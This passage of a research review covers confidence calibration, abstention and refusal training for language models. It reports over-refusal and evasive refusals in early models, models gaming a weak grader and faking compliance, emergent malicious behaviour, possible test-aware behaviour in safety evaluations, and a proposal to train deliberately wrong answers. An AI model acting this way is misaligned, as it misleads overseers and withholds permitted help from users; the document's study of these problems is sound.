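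One method, a filter, needed less compute. It prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true or false and turned the probabilities of those two words into a confidence score. The other method, a selector, used a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict which answers were right. The researchers adjusted both sets of confidence scores to match the observed success rate on another 500 TriviaQA questions.

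The results below are averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85. At a threshold of t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and an abstention scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong when answered | Score per 100 questions | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong when answered | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
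| Best of four reinforcement learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The extra answers came mainly from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released only 2 answers out of 2,000, while the selector released 21% and got 11% of those wrong. The selector scored 1.8 points per hundred questions higher than the filter, with a 99% interval of 1.0 to 2.6, and it scored higher in all three training runs. Most of that advantage came from the 0.65 threshold, where the selector scored 7.7 points and the filter 4.8.

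The table doesn't prove that selection is better than training the model to abstain. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning versions from 504, and none of the planned statistical comparisons tested one approach against the other. Results also varied greatly between training runs. For example, making the error penalty follow the stated threshold improved the score by 5.1 and 7.5 points in two runs but lowered it by 1.9 in the third. The selector did take much less time, with its three runs totaling 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

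The grading was also crude, since an answer had to match a reference exactly. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage over the filter on TriviaQA, but the team reviewed only a small part of the test. The study also covers only one model and only short factual questions.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

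The NQ-Open results show that a selector's confidences can become unreliable when users ask questions unlike those in training. NQ-Open is a version of NaturalQuestions, and Terven and colleagues used the selector on it without readjusting the confidences. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the released answers should be wrong, but 46% were. At 0.85, the limit is 15%, but 34% were wrong. The selector still ranked answers fairly well (79%, compared with 85% on TriviaQA), so the problem was mainly that its confidences no longer matched its accuracy. Part of the shortfall may come from the grading, because the selector's average score was close to zero after the human corrections.

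Other methods also transfer unevenly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their TriviaQA model on medical exam questions, where the training reduced the calibration error from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, the error stayed at about 0.29, although the ranking improved.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. They conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge, and report that their model's calibration error was similar to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training raised the ranking figure from 56% to 70%, but the calibration error was still 0.46, and the model got only 6% of the questions right. With a release threshold of 0.5, the system would have released a right answer or hidden a wrong one on 54% of the questions. Because only 6% of the answers were right, it would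 have released wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions, compared with about 80% before training.

A confidence estimate can also be well calibrated on familiar questions but poorly calibrated on others. Under a binary reward, the expected score that proximal policy optimization estimates is the probability of being right, so Wu and colleagues tested that estimate as a measure of confidence. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, its calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, its error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the stated confidence.

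A developer who knows what users will ask can collect a few hundred marked examples and use them to readjust the confidences, as Terven and colleagues did for TriviaQA. This can't cover every field a general chatbot is asked about, and the failure is hard to notice because the system still reports a confidence of 0.85 when that number is no longer accurate.

### Long answers

A single confidence score is not enough for a biography with nineteen true statements and one invented date, because the system can only hide the whole text, including the true statements, or show it all, including the date. The model can instead give a confidence for each claim, which works best when a checker can mark the claims one by one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on questions with several answers, such as those that ask for a list, and had it give a confidence for each item. The calibration error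 fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but the ranking figure rose only from 60% to 69%.

Usually, though, a checker can mark only the final answer. Wu and colleagues had a model divide its mathematics solutions into steps and give a confidence for each, then combined these into a single confidence to compare with whether the final answer was correct. Multiplying the step confidences gives the model the wrong incentive, because it can report a suitably low overall confidence in a failed solution without identifying any step as weak. For example, 80% confidence in each of ten steps multiplies to 11%. If the overall confidence is instead the lowest of the ten, the model has to give at least one step 11% to get the same result.

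Training with the lowest value worked better than training with multiplication. Steps that GPT-5 judged correct got a higher confidence than those it judged incorrect 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication and 62% before training. The calibration error for steps was still 0.26. The researchers propose highlighting doubtful steps and leaving the decision to the reader, rather than deleting them, because the rest of a solution may make no sense without them. The method needs a final answer that a checker can mark, which a biography doesn't have.

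### Confessions

When an agent has spent an hour on a programming task, the user may need to know that it skipped a test or ignored an instruction. A probability can't convey this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early experiment with a second output that reports such failures. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

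One example asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to make the letter look compliant, but some counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. Suppose an agent rigs a test and deceives the grader into giving the work a score of 1. If admitting this reduced the score to zero, training would favour staying silent. With separate scores, the work keeps its 1 whatever the confession contains, and an honest confession earns its own reward. The incentive to confess would disappear if the developer began using confessions to lower the main answers' scores.

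OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its responses, for example, it would have left 22% of the violations unreported.

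In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually reported nearly 100% of its failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a false account that satisfies a judge. This matters because the judge usually has no independent record of what the model did.

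Almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions therefore work better for shortcuts, where the model has evidence of what it did, than for gaps in knowledge. A model that mistakenly treats 15 June as a known birthday has detected no error to report. OpenAI also stresses that the experiment was small and that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

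### When the answer stays hidden

When the system hides an answer, the user goes without one, just as if the model had abstained. In the TriviaQA experiment, the model with only the threshold in its prompt gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones per hundred questions. The selector released about 26 right answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones. That avoided about 30 errors but lost 19 right answers, and users got no answer to 69 questions.

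Unlike a model that has declined, this system has an answer and an estimate of its quality, so it can do more than hide the answer. It can pass the question to a larger model or a person, or generate several more answers. Damani and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they sampled more answers and took a vote, and that weighting votes by stated confidence worked better than counting them equally. The system can also show the answer with its confidence, though like any hedged answer, this is more suitable for plot ideas than for medication doses.

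The release rule also needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits every user of a general chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) object that a reported confidence needs this external rule to become a decision. They instead train the model to decide whether to answer, using a confidence target that the user states in the prompt. In their comparison with RLCR, the two methods were about equally well calibrated on a 4-billion-parameter model, and theirs was less overconfident on a 30-billion-parameter model.

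## Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt

A student who half remembers the date of a treaty will write it down in an exam with no negative marking, but may say "I don't know" when a friend needs the date for an article. The student knows the same amount both times but adjusts to the consequences of an error. A language model could do this too if the prompt stated the penalty for errors. It could then guess in training or on an accuracy leaderboard and abstain when a parent asks about a dose, without a separate release rule to withhold its answers.

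Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for errors in the prompt. Their open rubrics add a scoring rule to each question, worded as either an error penalty or the equivalent credit for abstaining. For an ordinary accuracy test, the added rule is that only fully correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. Without a stated rule, a model has to guess the penalty for a wrong answer, and if it guesses wrongly, it loses points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

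### Four models, with and without stated rules

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a remedy for hallucination. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The remedy was the consistency check mentioned earlier, which withholds an answer when the model classifies its two independent attempts as inconsistent.

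They ran every model with and without the check, first on the plain questions and then with a scoring rule added to each question. Each arrow in the table goes from the score without the check to the score with it. As before, λ is the error penalty.

| Model | No rule stated, λ = 0 | No rule stated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
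| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is the ordinary accuracy test, where the check lowers every score. GPT-5's score falls from 0.49 to 0.42, although, judging by the other scores, the check also cut its wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. A developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would leave the check out. When the prompt states the rule, the check raises every score, whether there is no penalty or a penalty of 1.

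The gain of 0.01 or 0.02 with no penalty is less impressive than it looks because it comes from giving the model two tries, which a developer could also do on a test with no stated rule. When the rule was never to abstain, the model used the second step to choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Stating the rule does let one system choose the right procedure for each test.

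A penalty would also have favoured the check if the prompt had not stated it, as the second column shows. With the check in place, stating the rule added only 0.02 to 0.05 at a penalty of 1. Without the check, stating the rule had a larger effect on some models. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it gained from the check alone. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited most from being asked for a best guess. It had abstained on about a third of the plain questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 with the best-guess prompt.

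All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the prompt told it to answer only when it was 75% confident. The models were too confident to follow this rule accurately.

### Prompts alone

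The experiment changed only the prompts and the procedure around the models, not their weights. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach further by looking for a prompt that makes an existing model abstain on the right questions. Their prompt asks for a confidence score with each answer, states the payoffs, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The main version gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 70%.

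After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to find out whether it had been right to abstain. On PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. The difference, about 44 points, measures how well the model chose when to abstain, with zero being the score for abstaining at random.

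Removing each part of the prompt in turn gave these results for GPT-5 mini:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong when answered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 33 |
| Without a confidence score | 25% | 26% | 30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 38 |

The payoffs and principles made the model abstain more. Asking for a confidence score made it abstain less, which prevented much of the over-abstention. The principles brought the largest single improvement for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, which responded weakly to the payoffs.

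Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improved the choice of when to abstain by an average of 28.7% over the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions. The results ranged from an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini to rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. For GPT-5 mini, collecting the model's confidence scores and releasing only the most confident answers worked slightly better than the prompt.

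Under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini with the full prompt earned about 34 points per hundred questions, less than the 40 it would have earned by abstaining on all of them. A simpler prompt, which asked the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, would have earned about 45, although it made the model withhold more than half of its correct answers. The simpler prompt isn't a dependable substitute, because it made Llama abstain on 99.8% of the questions.

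Other results also suggest that the models don't calculate a threshold from the payoffs. Zong and colleagues multiplied each payoff by 100 in turn. An error penalty of 100 raises the threshold to over 99%, so GPT-5 mini should have abstained on nearly everything, but its behaviour depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that announced penalties of up to 100 points barely changed most models' answers. Kalai and colleagues stated their rules as credit for abstaining, but report similar results from a small test with penalties. Offering credit for "I don't know" in a prompt seems safer than stating a penalty for errors.

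### Training on many stated thresholds

Training could teach a model to follow the stated threshold more exactly. Wu and colleagues tried the most direct method. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the scoring rule, and set the reward's penalty for errors to the matching value, t/(1 − t).

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics problems with GRPO, but it didn't work. On competition problems, the model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It also abstained too much at a threshold of zero, where it should always have answered, so it often scored below a model trained with a binary reward. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise from training on so many thresholds at once, and turned to the confidence scores described in the previous section. Mohamadi and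 colleagues, who failed similarly when they varied the penalty, suspected that one model lacks the capacity to learn all the penalties.

He and colleagues trace the failure instead to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which, as noted earlier, can cancel out the size of a penalty. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two wrong answers and six abstentions. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at a threshold of 90%, but after the division a wrong answer gets the same advantage in both cases:

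| Stated threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | Advantage before division | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 90% | −9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. The size of the penalty affects the update only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training, so the updates carried almost no information about the threshold stated in the prompt.

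Leaving out the division restores the information but creates another problem. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards for a question by

(1 − t)^b

and raised b steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of training. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards for correct and wrong answers start at +1 and −9 and end at +0.1 and −0.9. The ratio between them stays the same, so the best policy does too. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it never learned to distinguish them.

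They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. The prompt stated a threshold of zero for a tenth of the questions and a random threshold of up to 90% for the rest. Averaged over eight tests, the smaller model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and on about 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they repeated Wu and colleagues' method on the same model, it again produced almost no change. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to adjust once the updates reflected the penalty, so limited capacity can't fully explain the earlier failures.

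The model could also still guess when told to. At a threshold of zero, the smaller version got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for ordinary RLVR. For the larger version, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. On competition mathematics, abstention changed fairly smoothly as the threshold moved in steps of one percentage point, even up to a threshold of 95%, which was beyond the range used in training.

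However, 81% is well short of the 90% that the prompt asked for, and the shortfall varied greatly between subjects. The next table shows how far the larger model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell below the stated threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. (Accuracy above the threshold counts as no shortfall.)

| Test | Ordinary RLVR | Trained on stated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
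| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 22 points | 0 points |
| HotpotQA | 4 points | 1 point |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 11 points | 7 points |
| AA-Omniscience | 27 points | 21 points |
| SimpleQA Verified | 37 points | 37 points |

In mathematics, the model met the threshold. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of SimpleQA questions, it did no better than a model that ignored the threshold. It abstained more than the RLVR model and so made fewer errors, but its remaining answers were nearly always wrong, and abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The model probably did poorly here because it was trained on mathematics problems and questions about supplied paragraphs, which gave it little practice in judging whether it remembered an isolated fact. Users most need abstention on such facts, for example birthdays and obscure dates.

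Terven and colleagues trained on factual questions with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested Qwen3-14B at 65% and 85%. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions that the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a comparison version where the prompts stated the same varying thresholds but the reward always used 75%, so tying the reward to the prompt added no visible control. Terven and colleagues had left out the division by the standard deviation, so that division wasn't the cause. But their reward was the same as He and colleagues' with b fixed at 1, the version that failed to distinguish thresholds. This may explain the weak result, though Terven and colleagues also trained on far fewer questions.

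### Permission to guess during training

A developer might not need the model to follow every threshold. It could be enough for the model to guess in training, where attempts are useful, without also guessing in ordinary use. Inoculation prompting has done something similar for other unwanted behaviour. The developer adds a prompt that asks for the behaviour during training, then removes the prompt afterwards.

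Training a model to write insecure code can make it act maliciously in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment in which the system prompt during this training included "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the trained models rarely acted maliciously. A plausible explanation is that the prompt already brings out the behaviour, so training does less to change how the model acts without it. This fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues (2025), cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), that prompts which bring out the behaviour more strongly also work better as inoculation.

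For guessing, the training prompt could be the open rubric's rule for λ = 0, which asks for a best guess. The model would make all the attempts that training needs, and the binary reward would reinforce guessing mainly when that rule is present. This is an inference from other behaviours, since there appears to be no published test on guessing. It has some support, because such prompts elicit guessing very strongly, as they did with GPT-5-mini.

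But inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malicious behaviour back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, even "You write secure code", brought it back to some degree. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activations that different prompts produced in Qwen2.5 models. A prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if its activations were similar to those in training, and this similarity was a better predictor than similar wording. The evidence is a correlation across two behaviours.

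When a user writes "just give me your best guess", it is harmless for the model to go back to guessing, because the user asked for a guess. The danger is that the model will also guess when a question only resembles an exam question. For example, a nurse might paste in a dosing problem with four options, and the model might treat it as a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

A more selective version could reduce this risk. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour only with training examples that show it. The other examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that reject the behaviour. The researchers tried this in six settings, including one on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For guessing, the exam rule would appear only with questions scored with a binary reward, and questions that reward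 abstention would have ordinary prompts. Training would need this second group anyway, because permission to guess in one setting doesn't teach a model when to abstain in another.

### Most users state no penalty

Hardly anyone ends a question with "an error loses nine points". Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely give a confidence threshold and that tests without stated rules are therefore closer to real use. A model could thus score perfectly on tests with open rubrics and still guess whenever the prompt contained no rule.

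A hospital can state the penalty in its own system prompt, but the developer of a general chatbot has to choose how the chatbot behaves by default. Developers already make this choice, deliberately or not. On the plain SimpleQA questions, the published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro abstained about 1% of the time, GPT-5 about 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%.

A developer could choose the default openly by leaving the rule out of some training prompts and scoring those with a moderate penalty for errors. Ordinary questions would then get a three-valued reward, and users who want different behavior could state a threshold. He and colleagues' results don't show that the two would work well together, because their prompts always stated a threshold.

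A better default would depend on how much harm an error could do. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model recognises differences in harm, if the penalties matched the harm. This would require putting a number on each harm, which they acknowledge is difficult. Open rubrics avoid this difficulty, but they measure only whether a model can act on a penalty it has been told.

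### Would models also behave differently in safety tests?

Developers rely on safety tests to predict how a model will act when nobody is grading it. If training teaches a model to act differently when a prompt mentions scores, the model might also learn to be more careful in anything that looks like an evaluation than it is elsewhere.

Some of the evidence above supports this objection. The inoculated models had learned to show a behaviour in response to one prompt, but other prompts that nobody had intended as triggers also elicited it. Prompt wording can also affect behaviour in tests of honesty, as it did for GPT-5 on Zhong and colleagues' impossible programming tasks. But none of these experiments trained a model on stated penalties and then compared its behaviour in safety tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, so the objection remains untested.

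An open rubric states the penalty for an error, which gives the model a legitimate reason to change how often it answers. A person who guesses in an exam but not at work isn't being deceptive. It would be a problem if the model responded to the presence of a score instead of the size of the penalty. Training can make that shortcut less rewarding by including some scored prompts with no penalty and others with a heavy one, so that the presence of a score doesn't indicate whether to guess. Developers can also state penalties in the system prompts of real products, so that such rules don't appear only in tests.

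These precautions suit training on varied thresholds better than they suit inoculation, which depends on a sharp difference between training prompts and ordinary ones. With either method, a developer would have to run safety tests on prompts that look like ordinary use and don't mention scoring, then compare the results with what the model does for real users. This comparison could still mislead if the model recognised the test from other clues and behaved differently in it.

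## Refusing harmful requests: ratings in training and refusals set at deployment

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, on rankings of responses by about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the contractors put helpfulness first when ranking responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers said the evaluation order reflected what they cared about, but they didn't use it in training because that would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

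The InstructGPT models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt asked for toxic text, their output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues name two difficulties with training a model to refuse. First, applications differ in risk, so a developer would probably want to adjust what the model refuses at the time of use. Toxic text, for example, does harm when a chatbot sends it to a customer but is useful for training a filter to detect it. Second, the model might refuse innocent requests, which is now called over-refusal. The researchers had at first asked contractors whether each response was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response.

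### When refusing is the safest way to score

Anthropic's early experiments had the opposite problem. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The reward model learned to score the less harmful response higher.

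A refusal such as "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two responses, so a model only has to recognise a harmful request to score well by refusing. Bai and colleagues expected this to be easier to learn than being helpful. Many of their earlier models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

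A simple rating scheme shows why this happens. Suppose a harmless response scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0. A refusal always scores 1, while an answer scores 1 with probability s, the chance that it is harmless. Refusing therefore has the higher expected score whenever there is any doubt that an answer would be harmless. A binary reward for correctness instead favors guessing whenever a guess has any chance of being right.

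Giving credit for helpfulness makes answering worthwhile again. If a harmless answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −H, answering pays when

s > H/(1 + H)

This is the formula for the confidence threshold, with the chance that an answer is harmless in place of the chance that it is right. If harm counts 99 times as much as help, the model should answer only when its answer is more than 99% likely to be harmless.

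Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The models also saw few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, because crowdworkers always picked the worse response. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

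### Asking for objections with explanations

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train such a model. They gave harmful prompts, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, to a model trained only to be helpful. The model first recommended an app. The researchers then prompted it to criticise its answer for harmful content and rewrite it. In the rewritten answer, the model advised against the hacking as an invasion of privacy that might also be illegal. The researchers fine-tuned a model on these rewritten answers. For the reinforcement learning stage, they replaced human ratings of harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared pairs of responses using a short list of written principles.

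The finished model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated it more harmless than earlier models that were equally helpful. However, the researchers had also changed the instructions so that crowdworkers had to choose the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless responses over the more evasive one. Under this rule, the older model's harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. Part of the new model's advantage therefore comes from the new instructions, which lower the scores of evasive responses such as "I can't answer that".

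Explanations can also become formulaic. With too much training, the *Constitutional AI* models responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading the responses.

Rating instructions had a similar side effect on InstructGPT. Raters often prefer confident factual answers, but Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to reward humility about what the model knows. They suspect this is partly why the model sometimes hedged on easy questions. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

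### A refusal token with an adjustable threshold

Even with better ratings, the refusal policy is fixed once training ends. Whether the model refuses is also partly random, because it samples a refusal like any other text. If it refuses a request 99% of the time, one attempt in a hundred gets an answer on average.

A 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, proposes a way around both problems. The developer trains the model to begin each refusal with a special token, which the system removes before the user sees the reply. The system can then refuse whenever the token's probability is above a threshold. The post suggests using one token for requests that are merely offensive, such as a racist joke, and another for serious harm, such as instructions for a bomb. The system would refuse if the first token's probability were above 50% or the second's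 were above 1%. If these probabilities were accurate estimates of harm, the thresholds would correspond to H = 1 and H = 99 in the formula above.

The developer could also turn the token off for trusted users, or for its own tests of what the model can do. But anyone with unrestricted access to the model could turn it off too. For that situation, the post suggests training the model to give convincing wrong answers instead of refusing, which would mean teaching it to hallucinate on purpose.

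Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, tested the idea on Llama 3 8B. They used about 10,000 training examples of declining five kinds of request: harmful requests, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, requests the system can't support, and requests that treat the model as a person. Their token therefore covers abstentions as well as refusals. Some versions of the model had a separate token for each kind. They also added about 1,000 "contrast" examples, requests that resemble ones to decline but that the model should answer.

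| Training | Harmful requests declined | Answerable requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| No examples of declining | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Examples of declining | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| With contrast examples | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| With contrast examples and one token | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| With contrast examples and five tokens | 99.2% | 11.6% |

The second row confirms the InstructGPT appendix's worry about innocent requests. The model learned to decline almost every harmful request, but it also declined nearly a third of the answerable requests. Contrast examples and tokens removed most of the increase in refusals of answerable requests without making the model less strict about harm. The last column overstates how often the model would refuse ordinary users on grounds of harm, because the answerable requests were chosen to resemble requests that should be declined for any of the five reasons, not only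 harm.

Separate tokens also gave finer control. When Jain and colleagues set the threshold of the single token to 10%, the model declined every harmful request, but the share of answerable requests it declined rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. With five tokens, they lowered the threshold for two of the reasons and left the others unchanged. The model then declined 94% of the questions with no definite answer, up from 86%, while the share of answerable requests it declined rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

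Training a model to decline one kind of question can make it decline unrelated ones too, unless the training data includes contrast examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended and questions whose time frame was unclear. The share of ordinary trivia questions it declined rose from about zero to about 15%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented the increase.

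The token doesn't fully determine the response. Of 1,048 responses that began with the declining token, 29 answered the request anyway, and of 323 that began with the answering token, 46 declined. Many of the 29 were sensible, such as a disclaimer that the model has no personal opinions followed by a summary of the scientific consensus. The token's probability was also poorly calibrated. By one measure, the expected rate of declining differed from the actual rate by an average of 27 percentage points. A simple rescaling reduced this only to 23. A developer would therefore have to choose a threshold by testing, because a setting of 1% can't be taken literally.

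### Scoring the output instead of the refusal

Many requests have both harmless and harmful uses, so a simple choice between answering and refusing suits them poorly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse based on a request's apparent intent. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording suggested harm slightly more strongly.

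Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the content of the response. One reward model gives it a safety score s from 0 to 1, with 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy and intermediate values for milder ones. Another gives it a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a clear explanation and safer alternatives. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, but not instructions that would make a theft materially easier. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

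| Response to a question about car theft | s | h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A bare refusal no longer scores well. But if the user says they want to harm someone, the policy still requires a polite refusal, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

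The product also sets a threshold for answering. If a fully helpful answer will score either s = 1 or s = 0, the model does best to give it when the chance of s = 1 is higher than the reward for its best refusal. The same rule applies in an exam that gives partial credit for a blank. If the only alternative is a bare refusal that scores 0.1, the threshold is 10%, but a useful refusal that scores 0.5 raises it to 50%. Rewarding good refusals therefore also makes the model more cautious. But the reward can't fall below zero, however dangerous the answer is, so the product alone can't raise the threshold to 99% for a question about weapons unless a refusal scores 0.99. In practice, the model can often avoid the risk by leaving out the dangerous details.

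### Does it work better than refusal training?

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the first, they trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
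|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers found the new models at least as safe and considerably more helpful. They also gave the lowest safety rating to fewer of the new models' responses, by a third in the controlled comparison and by half in the comparison with o3.

Automatic grading on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts gave similar results. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on requests with unclear intent and stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. The helpfulness of safe responses to malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. The human judgments are better evidence than this gain, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with useful alternatives up to 3, and the new training rewarded refusals that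 offer such alternatives.

The safe-completion model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. OpenAI's researchers think the extra failures were mostly mild, and their severity measurements support this. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

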